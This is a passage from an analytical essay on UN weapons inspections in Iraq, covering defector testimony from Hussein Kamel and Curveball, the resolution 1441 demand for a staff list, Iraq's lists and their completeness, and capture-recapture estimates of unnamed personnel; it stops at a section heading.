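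Kamel was wrong, or untruthful, on at least one important point. When Zifferero asked about a crash programme that Iraq had begun after invading Kuwait, to make a bomb from its reactor fuel, Kamel denied that there had been one. Iraq had already told the IAEA about it, and it also produced documents on the aborted effort, according to Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003).

UNMOVIC records that after Kamel fled, Iraq blamed him for hiding the programmes. Kamel, who had a reputation to protect, told his interviewers that this was a joke and that he was the one who had decided to disclose everything. Each side gained from blaming the other, so neither account of who ordered the concealment is very reliable without documents.

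Kamel also seems to have talked to governments. TIME's *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime* cites "authoritative sources" who said he had met CIA officials, which he denied. In October 1995 a British MP asked what information from him Jordan or the United States had passed on. Hansard (1995) records the government's reply that it would be inappropriate to comment, and that the latest UNSCOM and IAEA reports took account of useful information he had given. Ekeus had hoped to see Kamel again once UNSCOM had studied the Haidar Farm papers. Kamel returned to Iraq in early 1996, trusting assurances from Baghdad, and Saddam's security services killed him.

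### Kamel's view of Khidhir Hamza

At the same meeting Zifferero showed Kamel the first page of a fax the inspectors had received in April 1995, supposedly a letter to Kamel from a member of a special committee. Kamel called it a fake, pointed to mistakes in it, and guessed that another country's intelligence service, possibly Egypt's, had produced it. Zifferero replied that the inspectors had reached the same conclusion and that Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who had left the country, was "related to this document".

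Kamel answered that Hamza was "a professional liar" who had been useless, was always looking for promotion and could not deliver anything. He added that Iraq had interrogated Hamza and then let him leave.

Kamel's opinion of the letter carries more weight than his opinion of Hamza. He was the supposed recipient and knew how his subordinates wrote to him, and the IAEA had independently judged the letter false. The note does not show that Hamza forged it or even knew it was false. Kamel's contempt may have been fair, but he was talking about a former subordinate who had left Iraq before him, and he gave no example of Hamza lying.

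Even so, Kamel confirmed that Hamza had worked for the programme, in a design centre opposite Baghdad's Rasheed Hotel. A complete staff list should therefore have included him. Finding his name there would have shown inspectors that he had been in a position to know certain things, but not that he was telling the truth. They might also have had trouble finding it, because Kamel said that colleagues called him Hazem.

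### Curveball's employment history

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi who said he was a chemical engineer. CBS News later identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, who had arrived at a German refugee centre in 1999, according to the National Security Archive. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

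He claimed that Iraq had built several biological weapons plants on vehicles to evade the inspectors. He said that his own office had started the secret project in 1995 and that one unit had been producing agents since 1997. He named people who had worked on it, and said he was present when an accident during production killed 12 workers in 1998. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies relied mainly on his reports when they told policymakers that Iraq had mobile plants, and Secretary of State Colin Powell used the reports in his speech to the Security Council on 5 February 2003.

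Curveball's career was the easiest part of his story to check, but nobody checked it for more than three years. The Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service saw its job as passing reports on and left the checking to analysts. The analysts judged his reports by their technical detail, which showed that the plants he described could have existed but not that he had worked on them. The Germans would not let American officers question him. By 2001 two foreign services had noticed that satellite images of one site showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took. American analysts set this aside, speculating that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In the autumn of 2002 a German representative privately told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator, and in December one of the division's officers argued against relying on him. She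 pointed out that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described, and that some of his knowledge could have come from published material.

CIA analysts went to his old workplace only after the invasion. In September 2003 his former supervisors told them that the office had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the project began there. A relative said he had spent long periods abroad between 1995 and 1999. Travel records, which the CIA had by January 2004, confirmed that he was out of Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. The people he had named all denied knowing about such a project, and none of its supposed designers knew who he was. CIA officers first questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports that May.

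The denials alone would have settled little, because real participants in a secret programme might also have denied it. The dismissal and the travel records are better evidence because they concern ordinary facts that nobody had recorded to hide a weapons plant.

UN inspectors were in Iraq from late November 2002 to March 2003, and could in principle have visited the office before the war. But asking Iraq about one former employee by name would have exposed him, and CIA officers warned in early 2003 that exposure would get the family he had left in Iraq killed. It would have been safer to ask for the staff records of the whole office, or of several offices, with each person's start and end dates. Analysts might still have dismissed the records as forgeries, given how they had treated the wall.

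### What a defector's list is worth

A defector's list is a biased sample of the people in a programme. It covers the people he met, and he is more likely to remember his superiors and rivals than the technicians who worked nearby. The names he knows also depend on his job, since a minister knows the heads of projects and an engineer knows one project. A well-run secret programme keeps its sections apart, which narrows the list further.

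Defectors also want something from their hosts, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate the size of a programme, the number of people in it and their own role. The CIA thought that Curveball had lied to obtain permanent asylum, and one of its officers noted that he became less helpful once he was allowed to stay.

Exile groups may also coach defectors. The Iraqi National Congress, which opposed Saddam Hussein, brought US intelligence another source, who reported that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. American officers had judged him a fabricator by May 2002, but nobody withdrew his original report, so it resurfaced in the October 2002 intelligence estimate and in Powell's speech. The CIA concluded that the group had directed a different source, who described a possible new nuclear facility. It found no sign that the group had coached Curveball, and judged that the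 group's sources had a negligible effect on the overall assessments. Curveball, motivated by his wish for asylum, did more damage than the group's campaign.

If a defector named a chemist who did not appear in Iraq's declarations, the absence was only weak evidence against the defector's claim. Iraq had declared at most 13 per cent of its chemical staff, so a genuine member had at least an 87 per cent chance of being missing, and someone who had never worked there would almost certainly be missing too. If the inspectors had thought the defector as likely to be right as wrong, the chemist's absence should have lowered their confidence from 50 to about 47 per cent. The absence was a reason to look for the chemist in payrolls and directories and to ask for an interview. Only if those confirmed the name would it make sense to ask whether Iraq had left the chemist out on purpose or had read the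 question narrowly.

The absence of a project head's name would mean more. Iraq could hardly describe a project honestly without mentioning who ran it, so either the defector was wrong or Iraq had a serious omission to explain.

The same reasoning applies to a defector who does not appear in the files. The inspectors' own papers covered perhaps 80 per cent of the chemical staff, at the most generous estimate. If someone claimed to have worked at Muthanna and his name was in none of them, an inspector who had first thought the claim as likely to be true as false should have lowered the chance that it was true to about one in six. The inspectors could not have made this calculation for Curveball, because they had no staff records for a project that supposedly began in 1995. He had worked at his old office, but the date he left contradicted his story.

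## The demand of December 2002 and the list Iraq delivered

Staff records from Iraq would have helped inspectors test stories like Curveball's. The Security Council first gave inspectors a right to a list of staff in resolution 1441, which it adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002. The resolution gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) includes the full text.

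### The clause on names

Paragraph 7 of the resolution gave the inspectors nine powers. One allowed UNMOVIC and the IAEA to require Iraq to name "all personnel currently and formerly associated with" its chemical, biological, nuclear and ballistic missile programmes and "the associated research, development, and production facilities".

Under resolutions 707 and 1284, inspectors had to know whom or what to ask about, but now Iraq had to provide the names. When Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, wrote to the Iraqi government on 8 October about practical arrangements for the inspectors' return, they claimed the right to interview anyone in Iraq who might have relevant information. Their passage on interviews did not mention a list.

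The first American and British draft of the resolution, from early October, gave inspectors a right to "the names of all personnel associated with" the same programmes and facilities. CASI, a Cambridge group that campaigned against the sanctions, published the text. A later draft, published by Al-Bab, a website on Arab affairs, already has the clause's final wording, which adds that Iraq itself had to provide the names and had to include people "currently and formerly" associated with the programmes. Under the first wording, Iraq might have opened some files and left the inspectors to find the names. It could also have argued that nobody was associated with its weapons programmes because it no longer had any, an argument that the word "formerly" ruled out. It is unclear who proposed the additions. Blix may have contributed to them, since Council members asked for his comments on the draft,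 according to UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002).

The Council also dropped a proposal that would have affected who saw the names. The first draft let any permanent member of the Council request its own representative on an inspection team, with the same rights as the team's other members. American officials could then have worked directly with a list of Iraq's weapons scientists, and UNMOVIC would have found it much harder to answer accusations of spying.

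Iraq accepted the resolution on 13 November, reluctantly and even bitterly, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. Ten days later the foreign minister, Naji Sabri, sent his objections to the UN Secretary-General. He complained that accepted disarmament procedures did not include handing over "a list of names of all scientists and researchers of the country", according to Fox News' translated *Excerpts from Iraqi Foreign Minister's Letter*.

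Sabri was exaggerating, but the Council had worded the clause loosely. It wrote "programmes" rather than "weapons programmes", although elsewhere in the resolution it distinguished weapons work from chemical, biological and nuclear work that Iraq said had other purposes. It set no minimum range for the missiles, although Iraq was allowed to build short-range ones. Read literally, the words about facilities also covered everyone who had ever worked at Muthanna, whatever their job.

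A short list carried a legal risk for Iraq. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in its declarations, together with failure to cooperate fully, would be a further "material breach" of its obligations. Sabri objected that a submission of thousands of pages was bound to raise questions about its accuracy, and that the Council was looking for a pretext. The Council did not say whether a list of names counted as one of these declarations. If it did, accidentally leaving out one engineer could in theory have become part of a case for war.

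### The letter of 12 December

The Council gave Iraq 30 days to declare its programmes but set no deadline for the names, which Iraq had to supply only when the inspectors asked. Blix told Iraqi officials in Baghdad in November that he would ask for them. UNMOVIC's quarterly report on the talks does not mention this, but Iraq evidently understood. General Hossam Mohammed Amin, Iraq's chief liaison with the inspectors, said that Baghdad was drawing up the list and waiting for a formal request, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

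Iraq submitted its declaration on 7 December. It left names out of several chapters, explaining that it expected a request for them. That was a defensible reading of the resolution, since the Council had dealt with the declaration and the names in separate paragraphs. The omission was still a little odd, because Blix found that the weapons chapters were largely reworkings of declarations from 1996 and 1997, and Iraq had named people in its declarations of the 1990s. If the older versions of these chapters contained names, Iraqi officials must have removed them.

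Five days later Blix wrote to General Amir al-Saadi, the presidential adviser who had led Iraq's side in the talks on the inspectors' return. He asked for the names by the end of the year. That was less than three weeks after the letter, but about six weeks after his warning in Baghdad. He made one other formal request that winter, for a law forbidding any person or company in Iraq to work on banned weapons.

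Blix told the Council on 19 December that the letter had asked for everyone who was or had been associated with "some aspect" of the programmes. He had suggested that Iraq proceed "in pyramid fashion", starting with the leaders of each programme and going down through managers, scientists, engineers and technicians, but leaving out "the basic layer of workers". This made the job manageable in the time, and because the most senior people came first, the list would have been useful to UNMOVIC even if Iraq had not finished it.

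Lower ranks had more staff, so the length of the list depended mainly on how far down the ranks Iraq went. Based on UNMOVIC's later count of chemical staff, a list that included technicians should have had about 860 names in the chemical field alone, and one that stopped at engineers about 260.

The inspectors did not describe this boundary consistently in public. On 17 December, when reporters in Baghdad asked how far down the list should go, the inspectors' spokesman, Hiro Ueki, said it should run "from the top down to the level of scientists and engineers". Two days later Blix also included technicians. Iraq had Blix's letter and did not need to rely on Ueki's answer, but an official who wanted a shorter list could have cited it.

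### The handover

Al-Saadi and Amin held a news conference in Baghdad shortly before Blix spoke to the Council on 19 December. In the footage listed as Reuters' *Iraq to Hand Over List of Scientists Connected with Arms Programmes* (2002), al-Saadi promises the list on time and adds that "there are no details being worked out at all". If he meant that the two sides were not discussing who belonged on it, Iraq was deciding the doubtful cases alone. He also said the inspectors already knew everything about Iraq's programme. If the government believed this, or wanted others to, it had little reason to search old payrolls for forgotten technicians.

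The National Monitoring Directorate delivered the list of over 500 names in Baghdad on Saturday 28 December, three days before the deadline. The list was in Arabic, and UN officials in Baghdad began translating it, according to CBS News' *Iraq Gives UN List Of Scientists*. Copies went to UNMOVIC's headquarters in New York and to the IAEA in Vienna.

Blix gave the figures for his own fields in January: 117 people in the chemical section, 120 in the biological and 156 in the missile. These add up to 393, so the nuclear section must have had more than 100.

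Neither Ueki nor Blix said what, if anything, Iraq had written beside each name. The list probably did not give everyone's current job, because Blix was still looking to "further information by Iraq", or in some cases interviews, to show who had moved to permitted work.

Sabri defended the list in a letter of 30 January, which Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Aldouri, forwarded the next day (*Letter dated 31 January 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, 2003). He wrote that the names Iraq had given UNMOVIC were consistent with the "organizational chart" of staff that UNMOVIC had requested. He added that the UN's much longer list included drivers, porters, gardeners, guards and office staff who had nothing to do with the programmes.

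Sabri was right that Blix had excused Iraq from listing ordinary workers. But the pyramid Blix described to the Council was meant to include the people in each layer, while an organisational chart shows posts. A chart may have one box for the head of a laboratory and none for the twenty people who work there, so a plant with 1,000 staff can fit on a chart with 100 boxes. If Iraqi officials really did fill in a chart, they could have produced a short list without consciously hiding anyone. Sabri weakened this defence by describing the people Iraq had left out as "neither scientists nor technicians", which implies that he thought technicians belonged on the list.

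### What the request left open

Blix did not tell the Council how far back the list should go, and the word "formerly" set no limit. Read literally, it covered the chemists who had made nerve agents at the Al Hazen Ibn Al Haitham Institute in the 1970s. An official who dated the programme from 1981, as UNMOVIC did when it estimated the number of staff, would have left those chemists off unless they had worked in the programme later.

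Listing people who worked on current programmes was just as awkward, especially for missiles. Iraq declared the Al Samoud missile, then in development, as a permitted project, but admitted that it had exceeded the permitted range in 13 flight tests, once flying 183 kilometres. The clause in resolution 1441 covered the Al Samoud's engineers because they worked on a ballistic missile. In January, however, Blix spoke of personnel "engaged in proscribed programmes", and Iraq could hardly list the engineers under that description without conceding that the project was illegal.

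It was also unclear how closely someone had to be associated with a weapons programme to belong on the list. The day before Iraq delivered it, the IAEA interviewed Kathem Mujbel, a metallurgist at a state company, about aluminium tubes that the United States suspected were for uranium centrifuges. The IAEA knew that he had played no part in the past nuclear programme, and he told reporters that he had never worked on a prohibited project. He belonged on the list only if the tubes were for a secret programme, which the inspectors were trying to find out. Iraq could not have named him without admitting to such a programme, so its list was bound to be least useful on the activity that most worried the inspectors.

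The word "personnel" normally means employees, which would exclude suppliers. On the day of the handover, an IAEA team was reading the files of a private trading company that bought goods for Iraq's Military Industrial Corporation, the state body in charge of arms production. The company's clerks were not on the staff of any weapons programme, but they may have known more than many engineers about what Iraq had ordered abroad. They were arguably associated with "some aspect" of the programmes if the programmes had received any of the goods.

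Soldiers did not fit the pyramid well. Iraq could have listed the Chemical Corps officers at Muthanna as managers or scientists, but the missile maintenance battalion and the crews who handled filled munitions are harder to place. The exclusion of workers also let Iraq leave out any drivers and labourers who had helped with the unilateral destruction of 1991.

Blix did not tell the Council whether he wanted the names of people who had died or left the country. Taken literally, "formerly associated" includes both, so the list should have included Hussein Kamel, whom the regime had killed in 1996, and Khidhir Hamza, who had left Iraq. An official who thought the list was for arranging interviews might reasonably have omitted them. But UNSCOM's files went back to the 1980s and included people who had since died or emigrated, and anyone who compared Iraq's list with those files would have counted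 these people as missing. Listing them with the year they died or left would have let inspectors account for them.

Apart from the pyramid, Blix's briefings mention no guidance on these questions before the list arrived. The two sides did not agree until talks in Baghdad on 20 January that Iraq would supplement the list in line with the inspectors' advice (IAEA, 2003).

The request's vagueness had some advantages. If UNMOVIC had specified the establishments and projects it wanted covered, Iraq would have learned which ones the inspectors knew about and could have kept quiet about the rest. A precise definition also makes it easier for a government to argue that an inconvenient person falls just outside it. But the broad request allowed Iraq to defend almost any omission, because each one depended on what "associated" meant.

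The Council's wording offered a firmer test of who belonged on the list, because it gave the inspectors a right to the names of staff at the facilities as well as in the programmes. A payroll can show whether someone worked at Muthanna in 1988, and nobody has to decide whether the job had anything to do with weapons. Blix did not mention the facilities when he described his request to the Council. A list by facility would have been much longer and would have included Sabri's gardeners and porters, but UNMOVIC could have checked it against the Muthanna telephone directory.

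## How complete the list was

Blix could compare the December list with Iraq's earlier declarations and with UNSCOM's files. Both comparisons showed that many people were missing, but the number depends on whom Iraq should have included. Iraq kept adding names until four days before the inspectors left, so the figures that governments cited against it in January were out of date by March.

### The December list and its supplements

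The IAEA (2002) had announced over 500 names in December, 393 of them in Blix's three fields. A week after Iraq agreed to supplement the list, Blix (2003), in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, reported about 80 more names but did not say which fields they covered. They were probably missile staff, because at the end of February, in UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), he mentioned a supplement only for missiles and said Iraq was ready to provide the same in the other fields.

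UNMOVIC wrote in its working document on unresolved issues that Iraq had submitted names on four occasions by 6 March. One submission named 685 people associated with current missile projects, more than the entire December list. On 14 March Iraq handed over 183 more names from the past chemical programme.

The nuclear list also grew, passing 300 names by mid-February, as ElBaradei told the Council in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003), and reaching 430 before the inspectors left, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). UNMOVIC alone received 31 lists in total, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003), and five of them named people who had handled or destroyed banned material.

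| Date | Names | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2002 | Over 500 in all four fields | IAEA |
| 28 December 2002 | 117 chemical, 120 biological and 156 missile (393 in total) | Blix |
| 20–27 January 2003 | About 80 more in UNMOVIC's fields | Blix |
| 27 January 2003 | Over 3,500 in UN records for the same fields | Blix |
| 14 February 2003 | Nuclear list now over 300 | IAEA |
| By 28 February 2003 | Further missile names, number not given | UNMOVIC |
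| By 6 March 2003 | 685 for current missile projects | UNMOVIC |
| 6 March 2003 | Fewer than 132 chemical specialists listed, against over 325 in UN records for Muthanna alone | UNMOVIC |
| 14 March 2003 | 183 more chemical names | IAEA |
| By 17 March 2003 | Nuclear list now 430 | IAEA |

Iraq's lists from December, January and 14 March contain the names of 656 people in UNMOVIC's fields, if nobody appears twice. That is 19 per cent of the 3,500 people in UN files. The true share may have been somewhat higher, because Iraq also sent lists of people who took part in the unilateral destruction of 1991.

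The 685 missile names do not belong in that sum because they concerned current projects, while the 3,500 people had worked on Iraq's past programmes. But they do show that Iraq could produce a long list. In December it had named only 156 people from its past missile programmes, which included Project 144 with its hundreds of employees. Current staff were easier to name because Iraq presented the new missiles as legal, so it admitted nothing by saying who built them. It also presumably had up-to-date payrolls, whereas the staff of Project 144 had done their banned work more than a decade earlier. But in February UNMOVIC ruled that one of the new missiles, the Al Samoud 2, broke the range limit. Some of the 685 had therefore probably been working on a proscribed missile, although Iraq had not described their work that way.

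### Checking the list against earlier names

The lists could be checked without secret information by comparing them with Iraq's own FFCDs. Blix told the Council on 9 January that they left out some of the people named there. He gave no number, but two other figures give a minimum for the chemical field. Iraq had declared about 200 chemical staff by name, by UNMOVIC's later count, and it listed 117 in December. Even if all 117 were among the 200, the list left out about 80 people whom Iraq had once declared.

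Some of the 80 may have died or left Iraq, and others may have been ordinary workers, whom Blix had said Iraq could leave out. But Iraqi officials could not say they had never heard of these people.

Iraq's omission of people it had already declared is also poor evidence of concealment. The inspectors had held their names since the 1990s, so leaving them out hid nothing. A government trying to protect secret scientists would have done better to list everyone it had already declared and no one else. The omissions look more like carelessness or a narrow reading of the request. However, they don't show whether Iraq was also withholding the names of staff it had never declared.

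General al-Saadi, who received Blix's request, and General Amer Rashid could also have named their own senior staff without consulting an archive. UNMOVIC later counted both among a few men who had played crucial managerial roles in the banned missile projects. Rashid, a former oil minister, headed a commission that Iraq set up in January to search for weapons documents.

According to UNMOVIC's working document of 6 March, Iraq had listed fewer than 132 "experts, specialists, and technicians" for its entire chemical weapons programme. UNMOVIC's databases listed over 325 people who had done chemical weapons research, or had held responsible posts connected with producing the agents, at Muthanna alone. Iraq had named at most 40 per cent of that group, and this figure assumes that everyone on its list had held one of these roles at Muthanna. That is unlikely, since other establishments had designed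 munitions and bought raw materials for the programme.

This comparison answered Sabri's objection, made five weeks earlier, that the UN's records were full of drivers and porters, because UNMOVIC had counted only researchers and people with responsibility. Iraq's own heading included technicians, so Iraq could not say that it had listed no one below engineer. By UNMOVIC's later breakdown of the chemical staff, about 860 people should have come under that heading.

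Iraq handed over the 183 extra chemical names eight days after the date of the working document. In a press statement published by the IAEA the next day, the inspectors mentioned the new list alongside the figures of 132 and 325. With the new names, Iraq could have listed up to 314 chemical staff. That is close to 325, but this means little because the 183 may have been technicians or staff of other plants, and the inspectors did not say how many of the Muthanna group were among them.

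The speed of the response suggests that Iraq could have found many of these people in December, when it had sixteen days between Blix's letter and the handover. But Rashid's commission, which had wide powers to search industry, government offices and private houses, may have found old staff records in the meantime.

### The years after 1991

Most of Iraq's lists explicitly covered only the years up to 1991. This fitted Iraq's claim that the programmes had ended then, but it also meant the lists could not support that claim. The inspectors most wanted to know whether Iraq had started again after they left in December 1998, and lists that stopped seven years earlier could not show who might have been involved.

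The UN's own files were not much better for this purpose, because UNSCOM had stopped collecting information when its inspections ended. A microbiologist who graduated in 1999 would have been missing from both Iraq's list and the UN's. During the four years without inspections, Iraq had set up a new genetic engineering facility, and UNMOVIC estimated that staffing in the country's biological industries had risen by 10 to 20 per cent. The 3,500 names therefore measured only how well Iraq had described its old workforce, and nobody had a comparable figure for people who had joined since.

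UNMOVIC asked Iraq for a full declaration of the people associated with the proscribed programmes and for their employment records from 1998 onwards. The records would have shown whether former weapons staff had moved to ordinary jobs or had gathered again in one place. They would not have shown new recruits, whom UNMOVIC could have found only through workplace records. It did ask for original documents on the employment of "certain individuals" at chemical and biological plants that Iraq could have used for either civilian or weapons work.

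### What the 3,500 included

By Blix's comparison, Iraq's list had about one name for every nine in the UN files, but the two totals do not cover the same kinds of people. The UN files could include drivers and labourers, whom Blix had told Iraq it could leave out.

UNMOVIC's breakdown of the chemical workforce allows a rough correction. Doctorate holders, engineers and technicians numbered 860, or 43 to 57 per cent of the 1,500 to 2,000 people who worked directly on chemical weapons. If the same share of the 3,500 belonged to those grades, Iraq should have listed about 1,500 to 2,000 people across the three fields. Its 393 names would then be 20 to 26 per cent of the total, compared with 11 per cent by Blix's comparison. This correction probably overstates how complete Iraq's list was. Letters and scientific reports name senior people more often than labourers, so the files probably held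 a smaller share of ordinary workers than the workforce did.

Only the chemical field has figures good enough to calculate coverage, the share of people who should be on a list who actually are. The percentages below are maximums because they count everyone Iraq named as part of the group in question. The last column adds the 183 names of 14 March to the at most 131 that Iraq had already listed.

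| People who should be on the chemical list | Number | Coverage in December (117 names) | Coverage after 14 March (up to 314 names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone directly involved, high estimate | 2,000 | 6% | 16% |
| Everyone directly involved, low estimate | 1,500 | 8% | 21% |
| Names known from declarations and documents | 1,600 | 7% | 20% |
| Doctorate holders, engineers and technicians | 860 | 14% | 37% |
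| Researchers and responsible staff at Muthanna | 325 | 36% | 97% |
| Doctorate holders and engineers | 260 | 45% | Over 100% |

The figure of 860 comes closest to what Blix asked for. By that measure, Iraq had named about one in seven of the right people in December and perhaps one in three by the time the inspectors left. Even on the most favourable reading, in which the list should stop at engineers, Iraq had named only 45 per cent in December.

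By mid-March Iraq had probably listed more people than the programme had doctorate holders and engineers, a coverage of over 100 per cent. But an unknown number of those listed were technicians, so some of the scientists could still have been missing.

Iraq named 120 people from its biological programme in December, more than the 100 or so in UNMOVIC's later estimate of the direct workforce. The extra names may have been people at some of the 30 or so facilities that had contributed to the programme. On the numbers alone, this is the only section of the December list that could have been nearly complete. But UNMOVIC called its estimate a very rough approximation, and had based it on Iraq's declarations and on interviews. If Iraq had left the same people out of its declarations and its list, the estimate would have been too low and the list would have looked more complete than it was. This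 problem is more serious here than for the other sections, because Iraq had concealed its biological programme for longer than its chemical or missile work.

No reliable percentage can be given for missiles, because UNMOVIC had no estimate of the missile workforce. Removing the chemical and biological names from the 3,500 leaves about 1,800. Iraq's 156 missile names would be 9 per cent of those, but the 1,800 may include many people who never worked on missiles.

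Some of the published figures cannot be reconciled. In 2007 UNMOVIC wrote that Iraq had declared about 200 chemical staff by name, although by March 2003 Iraq had apparently named up to 314 in its lists alone. The figure of 200 may refer only to the FFCDs. UNMOVIC also counted 117 chemical names in January and "less than 132" in March without recording any chemical supplement in between. The biggest discrepancy is between the four submissions of early March and the total of 31 lists. Even a separate list for each of UNMOVIC's three fields on each occasion would make only twelve. Either most of the 31 arrived in the last days of the inspections or UNMOVIC counted them differently, for example by including the lists of people who had destroyed weapons. These discrepancies do not affect the finding that most of the people Blix wanted were missing from the December list, but they make any percentage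 for March unreliable.

### Estimating the names that nobody had

UNMOVIC's estimates of the workforce missed anyone who appeared in none of its sources, which made Iraq's lists look more complete than they were. Biologists counting fish in a lake have the same problem and use a method called capture–recapture to deal with it. The inspectors do not appear to have used this method, but it could have helped them estimate, from the overlap between two lists, how many people were on neither.

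The biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later makes a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch carry marks, the first catch probably took half the fish in the lake. Where *n1* is the size of the first catch, *n2* the size of the second and *m* the number of marked fish in the second, the estimate for the whole lake is:

*N = n1 × n2 / m*

The same method works with lists of staff in place of catches. Suppose that a state lists 120 people, that inspectors have 300 names from documents, and that 60 people are in both. Half of the listed people are in the documents, so the documents probably cover half of the programme, which would then have had 120 × 300 / 60 = 600 people. The two sources together hold 360 different names, which leaves roughly 240 people whom the inspectors cannot yet name.

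The calculation works only if people on one list are no more likely than others to be on the other. A state that wants to hide people can break this condition by listing mainly those it knows the inspectors have found. Suppose that 110 of its 120 names are also in the documents. The estimate then falls to 327. The two sources together hold 310 different names, so the inspectors would think that only 17 people were missing, when in a programme of 600 there would be 290. They might also take the large overlap as a sign of honesty, although the state had revealed only ten new names.

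Inspectors can guard against this by identifying the names that the state knows they have and making the estimate from the rest. Suppose the two lists share 108 names, 100 of which come from papers the state handed over. Using all the names gives an estimate of 333. Without those 100 people, the state's list has 20 names, the inspectors' list has 200, and 8 people are on both. That gives 20 × 200 / 8 = 500, and adding back the 100 brings the total to 600 again. This method requires some records that the state does not know about, such as the files of foreign suppliers.

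Honest mistakes also distort the estimate. If different spellings of Arabic names kept inspectors from matching 12 of the 60 people in the first example, they would count an overlap of 48 and estimate that the programme had 750 people. Differences in seniority have the opposite effect. The head of a laboratory is likely to appear both in the documents and on the state's list, while a technician may appear in neither, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

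For Iraq's chemical programme, UNMOVIC published all the necessary figures except how many of the 200 people Iraq had declared also appeared in the documents that yielded the other 1,400 names. If about 156 of them did, the method gives a workforce of about 2,000, the top of UNMOVIC's range. If only 100 did, it gives 3,000, and the share of the workforce that Iraq named in December falls from 6 to 4 per cent. Even the higher estimate might be too low, because Iraq had supplied some of the documents and may have been more willing to declare people who appeared in them.

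Blix also did not tell the Council how many of the 393 names were new to UNMOVIC. If 100 had been new, the list would have been more useful to the inspectors than one of 1,000 names already in their files, and it would have strongly suggested that those files were far from complete.

### The nuclear names

The IAEA took a much more favourable view of its part of the list, reporting in April 2003 that the 430 names covered the "great majority of essential staff" of the past programme. Yet 430 is about 6 per cent of the 7,000 scientists in Davis and Kay's estimate, so the nuclear part was no better than Blix's part by the standard that made his look inadequate.

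The IAEA used a different standard. It wanted the key technical staff. Dawn reported ElBaradei as saying in December that his agency knew "pretty much all the scientists" in the nuclear programme and would update its own list. In February he confirmed that Iraq's list included the higher-level key scientists known to the IAEA, and said he would keep asking about lower-ranking people whose work might matter. Iraq added about 130 names after that.

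This judgement has the weakness shown by the fish example, because agreement between the state's list and the inspectors' list is reassuring only if the inspectors' list is itself nearly complete. The IAEA had better reason than UNMOVIC to believe that it was. Its inspectors had taken organisation charts and payrolls from Baghdad in 1991, and by 1998 it considered all nuclear disarmament issues resolved. UNMOVIC had compiled a document covering about 100 unresolved issues, and any of the missing people might have been able to settle one.

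The IAEA also received each person's current workplace, which UNMOVIC was still asking for in March. Using the list and interviews with centrifuge experts, it worked out what many members of the 1987–1991 centrifuge group had done and where they had gone. Less than a third remained in the company that succeeded the group, and the IAEA concluded that the core of expertise appeared to have largely broken up. The list left out thousands of nuclear employees, but inspectors could still reach this conclusion because it concerned one group whose members they largely knew. They could not have ruled out a new team of people who had never worked on centrifuges before 1991 this way, so for that the IAEA relied on its inspections of factories and purchases.

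### How governments read the list

Washington hoped that private interviews with people on the list would prompt a scientist to reveal hidden programmes, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Iraq gives scientist list to U.N*. An incomplete list was a serious obstacle to this, because the people Iraq least wanted to name were the most likely to have something to reveal.

Blix told the Council on 9 January that the list was inadequate. Sir Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the UN, reported to London that the discussion had been "relatively low key", according to *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, part of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's public inquiry into the war. Greenstock thought Iraq's cooperation was more passive than active. His American counterpart, John Negroponte, called Iraq's declaration of 7 December a material breach and said that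 a continued failure to cooperate actively would be another.

Negroponte was harsher on 27 January than Blix, who had called the list inadequate. Negroponte told the Council that Blix had reported it to be "egregiously incomplete", according to the text in the Acronym Institute's *UNMOVIC/IAEA Report to UN Security Council*. He treated the short list as a failure to cooperate, separately from his complaints about the declaration, so he did not have to argue that a missing name was a false statement in a declaration.

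Negroponte also dismissed as legalistic Iraq's promise to add names on the inspectors' "advice", because the Council had demanded the names of "all personnel". He quoted the Council accurately, but UNMOVIC had asked for less when it excused ordinary workers, and Iraq could reasonably ask where the inspectors drew the line. His complaint is stronger about the people Iraq had named in its FFCDs but left off the list, since it could identify them without advice.

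Secretary of State Colin Powell argued the same day that if Iraq no longer had such weapons, it should willingly name everyone who had worked on its old programmes. The expectation was reasonable, but Iraq's failure to meet it was weak evidence that weapons existed. Iraq feared that foreign intelligence services would use the names, and it had omitted people the inspectors already knew, which gained it nothing. A government with no weapons left could have had the same fear and made the same omissions.

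The British government put less emphasis on the list. On 28 January Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, published ten questions for Iraq, drawn from Blix's report. They covered subjects such as nerve agent, anthrax, missiles and surveillance flights. None of their headings mentioned the list of personnel, though the last, on interviews, came closest.

On the day of Blix's report, Ambassador Aldouri told reporters that Iraq had cooperated actively and was willing to clarify any questions. Sabri's letter about gardeners and porters followed three days later. By March Iraq had taken a more practical approach. According to the Iraq Inquiry, UNMOVIC told Greenstock on 11 March that Iraq had supplied names of current and former personnel and was willing to provide more "in particular areas on request". The inspectors would still have to identify each gap before Iraq filled it, as they had with the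 chemical staff.

In his briefings that winter, Blix treated the omission of a chemist from the list mainly as the loss of a potential witness, not as evidence that Iraq had weapons. He said on 27 January that UNMOVIC made no presumption about whether banned items remained in Iraq. On 7 March he told the Council that Iraq had taken more initiatives since the end of January, and that their value depended on how many open questions they settled.

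## What inspectors did with the names: interviews, home searches and witnesses

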